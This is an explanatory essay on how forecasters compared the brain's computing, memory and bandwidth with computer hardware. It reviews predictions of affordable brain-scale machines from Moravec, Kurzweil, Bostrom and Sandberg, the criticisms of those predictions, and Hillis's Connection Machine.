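# Brain-scale parallelism, affordable hardware and the timing of artificial general intelligence

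## What brain-scale parallelism means and how it is measured

Brain-scale parallelism is the capacity to store about as many connections as a human brain and update them about as often. A human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, which signal to one another across something like 100 trillion junctions, or synapses. Each synapse carries about one signal per second, but all of them can work at once. An ordinary computer chip has far fewer working parts, but they run millions of times faster than any neuron can fire.

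Since the 1970s forecasters have used this comparison to guess when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as a person, might arrive. They express the brain's capacity in units that also fit a computer, then use the falling price of computing to estimate the year in which that much capacity will become cheap. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives the basic objection that hardware does nothing without software, and the right software may be very hard to create. A machine could therefore equal the brain in raw capacity and still do nothing of interest. The price of that capacity is also different from the price of simulating a brain, which requires knowledge of how real neurons connect and behave. It differs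 again from the price of a system that does what people do, which may work by methods quite unlike the brain's and need more hardware or less.

### The brain in figures

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. The researchers turned the tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples and scaled up. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reconstructs the four counts from the published averages. They range from about 79 to 95 billion, and a sample this small shows only that the average for men lies between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count that Goriely found used the same technique on five elderly women and puts their average between 61 and 73 billion. Differences in sex, age and brain weight do not clearly explain the gap. Roberto Lent, whose laboratory made the second count, has since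 defended the 86 billion figure against criticisms of sample size and method in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The disagreement matters little for comparisons with hardware, because the highest and lowest estimates differ by less than a factor of two.

Synapses matter more and are harder to count, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Carlsmith found that most estimates fall between 10^14 (100 trillion) and 10^15. *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research project on the timing of advanced AI, gives a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Published figures as a whole vary much more. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects neuron counts from 30 to 138 billion and averages from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying the extremes, and halving the results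 because every synapse joins two neurons, gives a range of 15 trillion to 2,000 trillion synapses. The usual round figure of 10^14 is thus on the low side of the likely range, and using 3 × 10^14 instead would triple the totals that follow from it.

How often a synapse is active depends on how often neurons fire. A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre to all the synapses at the far end. Electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells, so recordings overstate the average firing rate. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) estimates that around 90% of neurons fire too rarely for such recordings to detect, and that the average rate is 0.1 to 2 spikes per second.

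Much of the support for so low a figure comes from the brain's energy use. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) started with the energy that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses each minute. Lennie subtracted the energy that cells use for upkeep and to hold their resting voltage, which left about an eighth of the total for spikes. Dividing that remainder by the energy one spike uses, and then by the cortex's 19 billion neurons, gives 0.16 spikes per second for each neuron. Even when Lennie chose every assumption to lower the energy per spike, the result rose only to 0.94. On the best estimate, an average of 1.8 would require the cortex to use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

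Other neuroscientists use higher firing rates. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), describing research reviewed by Zahid Padamsey of Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar, reports an average of 4 spikes per second. It also reports that a spike reaching a synapse releases its chemical signal only about 20% of the time, which gives about 0.8 signals per synapse per second. Lennie's best estimate, with its assumed 50% failure rate, gives less than 0.1. One synaptic event (one signal passing across one connection) per synapse per second is therefore a fair round number, and more likely too high than too low.

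At one event per second each, 10^14 synapses produce 10^14 synaptic events per second. Carlsmith counts spikes arriving at synapses, allows for 0.1 to 1 per second per synapse and up to 10^15 synapses, and gets a range of 10^13 to 10^15 per second.

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Published figures range from 12 watts, in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, to 25 watts, the upper end of the range in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the brain makes up 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's resting energy, and that concentrating on a task raises the brain's consumption by only 5%.

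### Time-multiplexing

A machine does not need 10^14 parts in order to process 10^14 events per second. One fast circuit can do the work of many slow ones by attending to them in turn, which engineers call time-multiplexing. A graphics processor shows how far this goes. Engineers designed these chips to draw images by doing the same arithmetic on many pixels at once, and AI developers now rely on them for the same talent. A current high-end consumer model has some 20,000 arithmetic units running at over 2 billion cycles per second. At one operation per cycle:

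20,000 × 2,000,000,000 = 4 × 10^13 operations per second

Such a unit can usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single cycle. Manufacturers count that as two operations, which doubles the figure to 8 × 10^13. The simplest model of a synaptic event does the same calculation, multiplying the incoming signal by the synapse's strength and adding the product to the receiving neuron's total. Each arithmetic unit would have to simulate 5 billion synapses and could update each one about once every 2.5 seconds. That is slower than the brain's rate of one event per synapse per second, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the synapse count.

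Neuroscientists disagree about whether one multiplication and one addition capture enough of what a synapse does. If those two operations are enough, a card that a hobbyist can buy already performs about as many operations per second as the brain has synaptic events. But that card cannot run a brain-sized network, because it cannot hold the network or feed it to the arithmetic units fast enough.

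### Memory, bandwidth and the four measures

A machine that simulates a brain has to store the strength of every synapse. One byte can distinguish 256 levels of strength. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take 100 terabytes. A consumer graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory, which is thousands of times too little.

One byte per synapse is also a minimum for copying a real brain, because it records how strong a connection is but not which neurons it connects. Nowinski calculated that identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 5 bytes, and identifying one of its terminals takes 2 more. Recording both ends of a synapse then takes 14 bytes, or 9 if the machine stores the sending neuron's identity once for all its outputs. For 10^14 synapses, that is roughly a petabyte (1,000 terabytes). An artificial network with regular wiring, in which every unit of one layer feeds every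 unit of the next, doesn't need this extra storage because its wiring follows a rule.

When a simulation lacks the memory to store data, it can also use a rule to regenerate that data as needed, though this takes more arithmetic. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic strengths of a simulated brain and so had the computer regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

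Four measures cover most of what a comparison between brains and machines needs:

- FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, counts arithmetic: additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions of numbers held in a form of scientific notation. A chip's rating depends on how many digits each number carries, so a figure for 16-bit numbers does not compare directly with one for 64-bit numbers.
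- Memory capacity is the number of bytes a machine can hold within quick reach of its processors.
- Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from or write to that memory.
- TEPS, or traversed edges per second, counts how fast a machine follows the links of a large network. It serves as a proxy for communication inside the machine.

Bandwidth matters because computers have kept memory and processor separate since the 1940s, so each number has to travel from where it is stored to where the arithmetic happens. In a brain, a synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it to the signal. Carlsmith warns that arithmetic units without enough memory or bandwidth will be "some combination of useless and inefficiently idle", and so declines to say, on the basis of FLOP/s alone, which actual computers could match a brain.

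The specifications of Google's TPU v7, a leading AI chip, show the imbalance. The computer architect John Hennessy lists them in the lecture slides *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026). The brain column below assumes 10^14 synapses, each with one byte and one event per second, and that each event requires one operation and reading one byte.

| Measure | Brain, in round figures | One TPU v7 | Chips needed |
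|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 trillion FLOP/s | 2,300 trillion FLOP/s (16-bit) | 0.04 |
| Memory capacity | 100 terabytes | 0.192 terabytes | 521 |
| Memory bandwidth | 100 terabytes per second | 7.37 terabytes per second | 14 |

A single chip can do 23 times the arithmetic this crude brain model needs, but storing the model's synapses would take more than 500 chips. A forecast based only on FLOP/s can therefore underestimate the number of chips needed by a factor of ten thousand.

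Chips' arithmetic speed has been growing faster than their memory bandwidth. Between the TPU v2 and the TPU v7, arithmetic speed grew 50-fold and bandwidth only 12-fold, so the v7 can perform about 310 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with about 77 for the v2. A synaptic event requires only one or two operations per byte, so a TPU v7 that processed synapses one at a time would leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. AI companies reduce this idle time by reading each number once and applying it to many users' requests together. This wouldn't work for a single brain, because its synapses serve only its own signals.

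Parallelism does help with a related difficulty, latency, which is the delay between requesting a number and receiving it. A chip with thousands of units can do other work while it waits for a request. But as Hennessy writes, "Massive parallelism hides memory latency–not BW [bandwidth] limits". When the memory channel is full, adding units only lengthens the queue of requests.

Moving data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. Hennessy gives 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for multiplying two 16-bit numbers and 1,300 to 2,600 for one access to a separate memory chip. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a comparison in which fetching two 32-bit numbers takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A machine that made a separate memory access for each of 10^14 events per second, at 1,300 picojoules per access, would draw 130 kilowatts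 for memory alone. The brain's 20 watts come to 0.2 picojoules per event, and that includes the energy for everything else the brain does. Real machines do better because they fetch neighbouring numbers in blocks, although much of each block is not used when few of a network's neurons fire at any moment.

Communication takes a lot of energy in the brain too. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, attribute about 0.2 watts to computing in the cortex and more than twenty times that to sending signals over long distances. The split depends on how computing and communication are defined, and their definitions differ from those in earlier energy budgets.

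The remaining constraint is traffic between chips. Five hundred TPUs together have nearly forty times the memory bandwidth the table requires, but a neuron on one chip will often need to signal to neurons on another. TEPS is an attempt to measure this kind of work. The unit comes from the Graph 500 benchmark, which has a computer generate a large random network and times how long it takes to explore outwards from a starting point along every link. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) applies the unit to the brain by treating neurons as points and synapses as links, so that each spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversal. The round figures above again give 10^14 traversals per second.

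Following a link in the benchmark is only loosely equivalent to a spike crossing a synapse. The benchmark's networks have about 32 links per point, whereas a neuron has thousands. Random links are also hard for a computer to follow, and the brain's wiring would be easier if it is mostly local. However, the exact timing of a spike may carry information that a traversal does not. AI Impacts still prefers communication to arithmetic as a measure in one respect, because researchers can count spikes crossing synapses but don't know how many "operations" a brain performs.

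### Sequential steps and Amdahl's law

Extra processors help only with work that a machine can divide. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the point in 1967, and the formula that bears his name gives the greatest possible gain in speed. If a fraction *p* of a job can be shared among *N* processors and the rest has to run in sequence, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If 95% of a job can be divided among processors, running it on 20,000 processors instead of one makes it just under 20 times faster. The divisible part then takes almost no time, but the remaining 5% takes as long as before, so even a million processors would not raise the speedup above 20.

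This limit is especially severe for brains because each of their steps is slow. AI Impacts notes that a neuron needs one to four milliseconds to recover after firing, which caps it at 250 to 1,000 spikes per second, and that passing a signal to the next neuron also takes a few milliseconds. A person can recognise a face or understand a spoken word in about half a second. At five milliseconds a step, that is enough time for 100 sequential steps, while a graphics processor completes a billion cycles in the same period.

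So the brain's method for fast tasks must perform an enormous number of operations in parallel and need very few sequential steps. By Amdahl's law, because the sequential part is tiny, adding processors keeps speeding up the work until there are a great many of them. The method also suits time-multiplexing, since a fast chip can work through all the operations in one step before starting the next.

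The brain's method isn't necessarily the best one for a computer. In the discussion under *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that evolution would never have found a way of seeing that took 1,000 sequential steps per image, because brains are too slow to use it. A chip could use it easily. Another participant replied with the example of *Portia*, a jumping spider known for examining a scene slowly, piece by piece, which suggests that even an animal can manage with fewer neurons if it has time to wait. The hundred-step limit doesn't apply to slow thought, since someone who spends an hour on a proof has time for several hundred thousand steps in a row.

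### Three meanings of "affordable"

Forecasts of affordable brain-scale hardware use at least three price thresholds. The oldest is about $1,000 for a machine, the price of a personal computer, which the roboticist Hans Moravec popularized. The second is about $1 million for a project, which many universities and small companies could finance. The third is a running cost below about $100 an hour, which AI Impacts chose to compare a machine with a well-paid person.

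Spreading a machine's purchase price over its working life makes these thresholds comparable. AI Impacts spreads the cost of supercomputers over three years, or about 26,000 hours. On that basis, excluding electricity and staff, a $1,000 machine costs 4 cents an hour and a $1 million machine costs $38. A budget of $100 an hour would pay for a $2.6 million machine. The project and wage thresholds are therefore close together, and the $1,000 machine is a far stricter test than either.

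The choice of price threshold moves forecasts by more than a decade, even among forecasters who agree about the brain and the trend in prices. In 2015 AI Impacts guessed that communication capacity per dollar grew tenfold every four years. At that rate, it would take almost 14 more years for hardware that had just become competitive at $100 an hour to be available in a $1,000 machine.

All three prices are also for running a finished system. Training, the process that sets a model's internal numbers, can take far more computation. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

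## 1976 to 2008: the first forecasts of cheap brain-equivalent computers

Forecasts of cheap brain-scale hardware go back at least to the mid-1970s, when Hans Moravec was a student at Stanford. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) predicted that in about ten years, $1 million would buy a computer equal to a human brain. He used the PDP-10, the mainframe on which AI researchers did most of their work in the 1970s, as his point of comparison.

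Moravec estimated the gap between the PDP-10 and the brain in two ways. He first assumed that in human vision, about a thousand successive layers of neurons each apply one simple operation, such as finding edges, to a million-point image ten times a second, for a total of 10,000 image operations per second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this figure to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. He also counted changes of state. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch on or off once a millisecond, the brain produces up to 40 trillion bits per second, which he put at about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

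In 1976 about $1,000 bought a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so $1 million bought a thousand of them. Human equivalence would take a million, a thousand times as many. Prices had been falling tenfold every five years, and at that rate $1 million would buy only 100 times as much computing power after a decade. Moravec expected microprocessors to speed up the fall in prices enough to provide the remaining factor of ten.

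Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought that existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough, though he allowed that the shortest route might include Moravec's millionfold increase. By Moravec's own figures, a computer could do everything the visual system does with one picture in a thousand operations of 160 seconds each, which would take less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if speed were the only obstacle, Moravec should have been able to show a computer seeing, though very slowly.

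### The retina estimate

Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it unusually well, and robot-vision programs do some of the same work, so it suggests a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
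2. It processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
3. A robot-vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

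Ten years later, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Moravec reached the same total by comparing weights. This time he counted only the 0.02 grams of retina that process the image, not the light-sensing cells. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, a figure he rounded up.

A computer running at 100 million MIPS could execute 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. His figure therefore estimates the computing power needed to do the brain's work, and simulating a brain would take more.

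Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte per synapse. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his speed estimate, about the ratio that computers had kept since the first electronic machines, and he took the agreement as a sign that both estimates were sound. The ratio no longer holds, and graphics cards now have far less memory relative to their speed.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. He had no independent evidence for that fraction, so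 this comparison adds little support for his estimate.

### A $1,000 brain in the 2020s

The best supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no sense in spending that much on one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He wrote that human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

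Moravec (1998) estimated in the chapter *Power and Presence* that the personal computers of 1997 ran at just over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of what he thought was needed to match a brain. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 would take until 2017 at the 1990s rate, 2027 at the 1980s rate and 2037 at the pre-1980 rate. Moravec forecast the 2020s, with home computers reaching 100 million MIPS before 2030.

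Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, questioned the $1,000 threshold. A $1,000 machine that did a person's job could earn several hundred times its price, so Grace used a threshold of $1 million instead.

Moravec cared about cheap machines because he believed that AI improves as fast as its researchers' hardware does. General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, because research groups moved from multimillion-dollar mainframes in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the 1980s that were little faster. After 1990 the power available to these groups doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Moravec gave the example of programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and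 at 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

Moravec changed his forecasts several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that by the late 1970s he expected only a supercomputer to provide the necessary power, and only after about 20 years of effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons, estimated a requirement of 10^13 operations per second, and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, which raised the requirement tenfold, but prices had begun to fall faster, and he settled on a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

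In 2008 he lengthened the forecast. A typical personal computer was still at least 10,000 times too slow, and he now expected the gap to close in "about 20 or 30 years", between 2028 and 2038. That implies that computer speed would double every 18 to 27 months, compared with every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

### Bostrom's range

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's figure as the lower end of a range. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, calculated the upper end by counting signals:

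10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal ≈ 10^17 operations per second

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for access to such a machine. Bostrom's dates are earlier than Moravec's mainly because he was asking when the hardware would first exist, at a cost of around $100 million.

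Bostrom updated the paper four times. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. That was well above Moravec's estimate and within the predicted period, yet Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In March 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He explained that the paper had set out the case for expecting it by then, without denying that there was also a case against.

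### Kurzweil's multiplication

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections too, but he was interested in the personal computer. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, multiplied three numbers:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

The best neural-network hardware Kurzweil cited was 150 million times slower than the brain. He expected both the number of circuits and the speed of each to double every 18 months, quadrupling capacity. On that basis, a personal computer would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory in 2019. If he had assumed that capacity would only double every 18 months, the date for matching the brain's speed would have been about 2033.

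*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists a 1999 brain estimate by Kurzweil that uses the same three numbers. In his early-2000s Edge talk, *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said $1,000 would buy that much computation in about twenty years.

By 2005, in the book *The Singularity Is Near*, he had two estimates. About 10^16 calculations per second would reproduce the function of every brain region. Simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19, because each signal would then need 1,000 calculations. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), fits a formula to the computers of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

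log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

S reaches 10^16 in about 2023. Its doubling time falls from 14 months in 2005 to 11 months in 2023. Kurzweil attributes this acceleration to better computers helping engineers design the next ones, and to exponential growth in spending on computing. Because of the acceleration, even the 10^19 estimate delays the $1,000 machine only to about 2031.

His other dates from 2005 don't agree with the formula. In a Forbes article excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he used the semiconductor industry's projections to estimate that $1,000 would buy 10^16 by around 2020. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* cites the book's figure of 10^17 for $1,000 in the early 2030s, roughly a hundredth of what the formula gives.

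Bostrom's upper figure and Kurzweil's product are both based on 100 to 200 signals or calculations per second at every synapse. At the more realistic rate of one signal per second, with one calculation per signal, Kurzweil's product falls to 10^14, the same as Moravec's estimate.

### The 2008 emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom were interested in whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Their report grew out of a workshop that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held in 2007. It distinguishes eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most participants thought that emulation would require something between the fourth level and the sixth:

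- A spiking neural network treats neurons as units that send pulses across 10^15 connections, and updates them 1,000 times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom list a requirement of 10^18 FLOP/s.
- An electrophysiological model divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments and tracks the voltages and currents in each. At 1,000 operations per compartment and 10,000 updates a second, it needs 10^22 FLOP/s.
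- A model of the metabolome, the cell's small molecules, adds the concentrations of 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments. That takes 10^25 FLOP/s.

Their inputs for the spiking network, with ten operations per connection, actually multiply to 10^19. By their rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in the requirement adds about five years.

They converted these requirements into dates by extending two price trends. Computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. On a $1 million budget, the spiking network becomes affordable in 2042 on the ordinary trend and in 2019 on the supercomputer trend. The corresponding dates are 2068 and 2033 for the electrophysiological model, and 2087 and 2044 for the metabolome model. A project with $1 billion could start 19 years sooner on the ordinary trend and 11 years sooner on the supercomputer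 trend. All the dates are for hardware that runs the models in real time, and they leave out the work of scanning a brain and interpreting the scans.

Memory looked easier to afford. The same $1 million would buy enough for the spiking and electrophysiological models by 2019, and for the metabolome model by 2029. But Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that memory capacity per dollar rose tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took 18.9 years to improve as much. Updating everything in memory would therefore take longer and longer as memories grew, and an emulation might have to use many processors, each with its own memory.

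Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are detailed enough. Sandberg later replaced the single dates with a simulation that combines many random draws of the uncertain quantities. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith instead considered how much computing power it would take to match what a brain can do, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

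### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Method | Requirement (operations per second) | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | PDP-10 compared with vision and with switching neurons | A million PDP-10s | $1 million | About 1986 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | Neurons × connections × rate | 2 × 10^16 | A personal computer | 2012 |
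| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Bostrom, 1998, lower end | Moravec's estimate | 10^14 | A top supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper end | Neurons × synapses × rate × bits | 10^17 | A top supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and early 2000s | Neurons × connections × rate | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | Early 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of each brain region | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2020 or 2023 |
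| Moravec, 2008 | Retina, scaled by weight | 10^14 | A personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Spiking neural network | 10^18 | $1 million | 2019 or 2042 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 million | 2033 or 2068 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Metabolome | 10^25 | $1 million | 2044 or 2087 |

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's 1998 paper appeared with critical comments and his replies. In one comment, Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the emulation roadmap, objected that the retina may be a poor sample of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and repetitive, and it has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more computing. Sandberg also preferred to scale by number of neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so using this ratio instead of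 Moravec's factor of 100,000 lowers the requirement to between 10^12 and 10^13 instructions per second. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but by this arithmetic it is too large. In a separate estimate, Sandberg counted signals between groups of cortical neurons and got 10^16.

Moravec answered that volume is the better guide. Two small neurons use as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per cell. He conceded that extrapolating from the retina could produce an error in either direction. The retina must be thin and transparent, so its computing may have evolved to be unusually compact, which would make his figure for the brain too high. The figure could also be too low, because the rest of the brain doesn't have that constraint and may have evolved better solutions. He rejected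 counts of signals because the same amount of switching can yield very different amounts of useful computation.

Bostrom thought the retina was, if anything, more efficient than the cortex, because edge detection is a basic task that evolution has had ample opportunity to optimise. In 2005 he added that a similar calculation for the early stages of hearing had also given 10^14 for the whole brain. This is useful support because it comes from a different sense, but it is still based on early sensory processing. Nobody could make the same calculation for planning or language because no one knew which program to compare them with.

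### Assuming steady price declines

Moravec knew that engineers kept predicting the end of progress in chips. In the mid-1970s they had warned that circuit details could not shrink much below 3 micrometres, and by the late 1990s details were approaching 0.1 micrometres. He answered the new warnings by saying that laboratories always have alternatives waiting and that industry pays to develop them when the need becomes acute. Bostrom was more cautious and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012.

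Progress had not been steady even before then. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted curves to 20-year stretches of price data, the time for a tenfold gain per dollar clustered around 3.5, 4.4 and 8.7 years. Progress was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, when Moravec had expected it to accelerate. Kurzweil's formula was soon too optimistic as well. For 2008 it gives about 3 × 10^11 calculations per second for $1,000, while Moravec rated a $1,099 Apple laptop of that year at 10^10 instructions per second. The units differ somewhat, but that can hardly explain the 30-fold gap.

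In the roadmap, switching from the price trend for supercomputers to the one for ordinary computers delays the forecast date for the spiking network by 23 years and for the metabolome model by 43. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing requirement would shift these dates much less.

### Hardware without software

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged the link between hardware and AI progress. He pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the main thing missing was knowledge, and faster machines might not help with those. Hanson also noted the awkward implication that if the power of each researcher's computer sets the pace, a funder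 could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers each start with a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Their computers reach that power in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have enough power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that so few people could get through the necessary trial and error in time. He therefore accepted that hardware alone was not enough, but insisted that a lack of it was what held AI back "under current circumstances". Hanson answered that the model still left out the crucial quantity, the number of trials that success would take.

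Kurzweil never claimed that hardware alone would suffice. In 1992 he wrote that a system's organisation matters at least as much as its capacity, and that the system must then learn, as a child does over a couple of decades. He proposed copying the design from brain scans. Bostrom also expected the design to draw on the brain, and made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

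The record-holding supercomputer of 2005 had more power than Moravec thought human-level AI required, yet it did not produce human-level AI. This counts against the strongest form of his view, but it is weaker evidence against what he actually argued, because AI researchers did not have routine use of that machine. Grace's test provides stronger evidence, because by 2015 hardware that met Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour. Grace observed that if the estimate were right and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun.

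Moravec had said he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain but still could not perform some human or animal skill. In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he also answered those who, like McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough. He granted that this might seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

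Some later experience supports Moravec. The blog New Savanna (2026) published part of an essay by a researcher who had spent months at Oxford designing specialised AI architectures. In early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computing beat them, and the researcher came to see Moravec's 1976 essay as an early statement of the lesson that more computing can beat specialised design. That extra computing went into training, whereas Moravec's 100 million MIPS was for a finished machine. In 1998 he expected manufacturers to train robots on central computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the one inside each robot, then copy the results into every machine they sold.

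## 1983 to 2012: parallel computing moves from supercomputers to graphics cards

While Moravec waited for ordinary computers to get faster, Danny Hillis, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to build a computer organised more like a brain. *The Connection Machine* (Hillis, 1981) proposed a network of perhaps a million small cells, each with its own processor and memory, that would store knowledge as links between concepts. In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (2024), Hillis recalled that the artificial neural networks of the time were tiny and did not work well, and that he thought this was because they were too small. He called his computer the Connection Machine because it was meant to simulate connected networks of neurons.

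### The Connection Machine

In a doctoral thesis with the same title, Hillis (1985), in *The Connection Machine*, compared the switching speed of a brain with that of a large computer:

Brain: 10^10 neurons × 1,000 switches per second = 10^13 per second

Computer: 10^9 transistors × 10^9 switches per second = 10^18 per second

By these figures, the computer should have been 100,000 times as powerful as the brain (the thesis gives 10,000). Yet a person could describe a picture in one sentence almost effortlessly, while Hillis thought the fastest computers would need days to do the same.

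Hillis put much of the blame on the separation of memory from processor. The processor took up only 2 or 3% of a large computer's silicon, and the rest was memory, almost all of it idle at any moment. Hillis estimated that a large computer achieved less than a thousandth of its 10^18 possible switching events. But even a thousandth would be 100 times his figure for the brain, so idle silicon cannot explain the whole gap. Hillis had counted one event each time a neuron fired, although each firing reaches thousands of synapses. He also acknowledged that nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking.

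His solution was to give each small piece of memory its own processor, and each processor one item of data. A million-pixel image uses a million processors, one per pixel. To average each pixel's four neighbours, every processor passes its value right, left, up and down, and adds up the values it receives. The machine then does four million additions in the time normally needed for four. If each processor instead holds a concept, the processor for "my apple" could follow a link to "apple" and another to "red", and so infer the apple's colour, while other processors followed other links.

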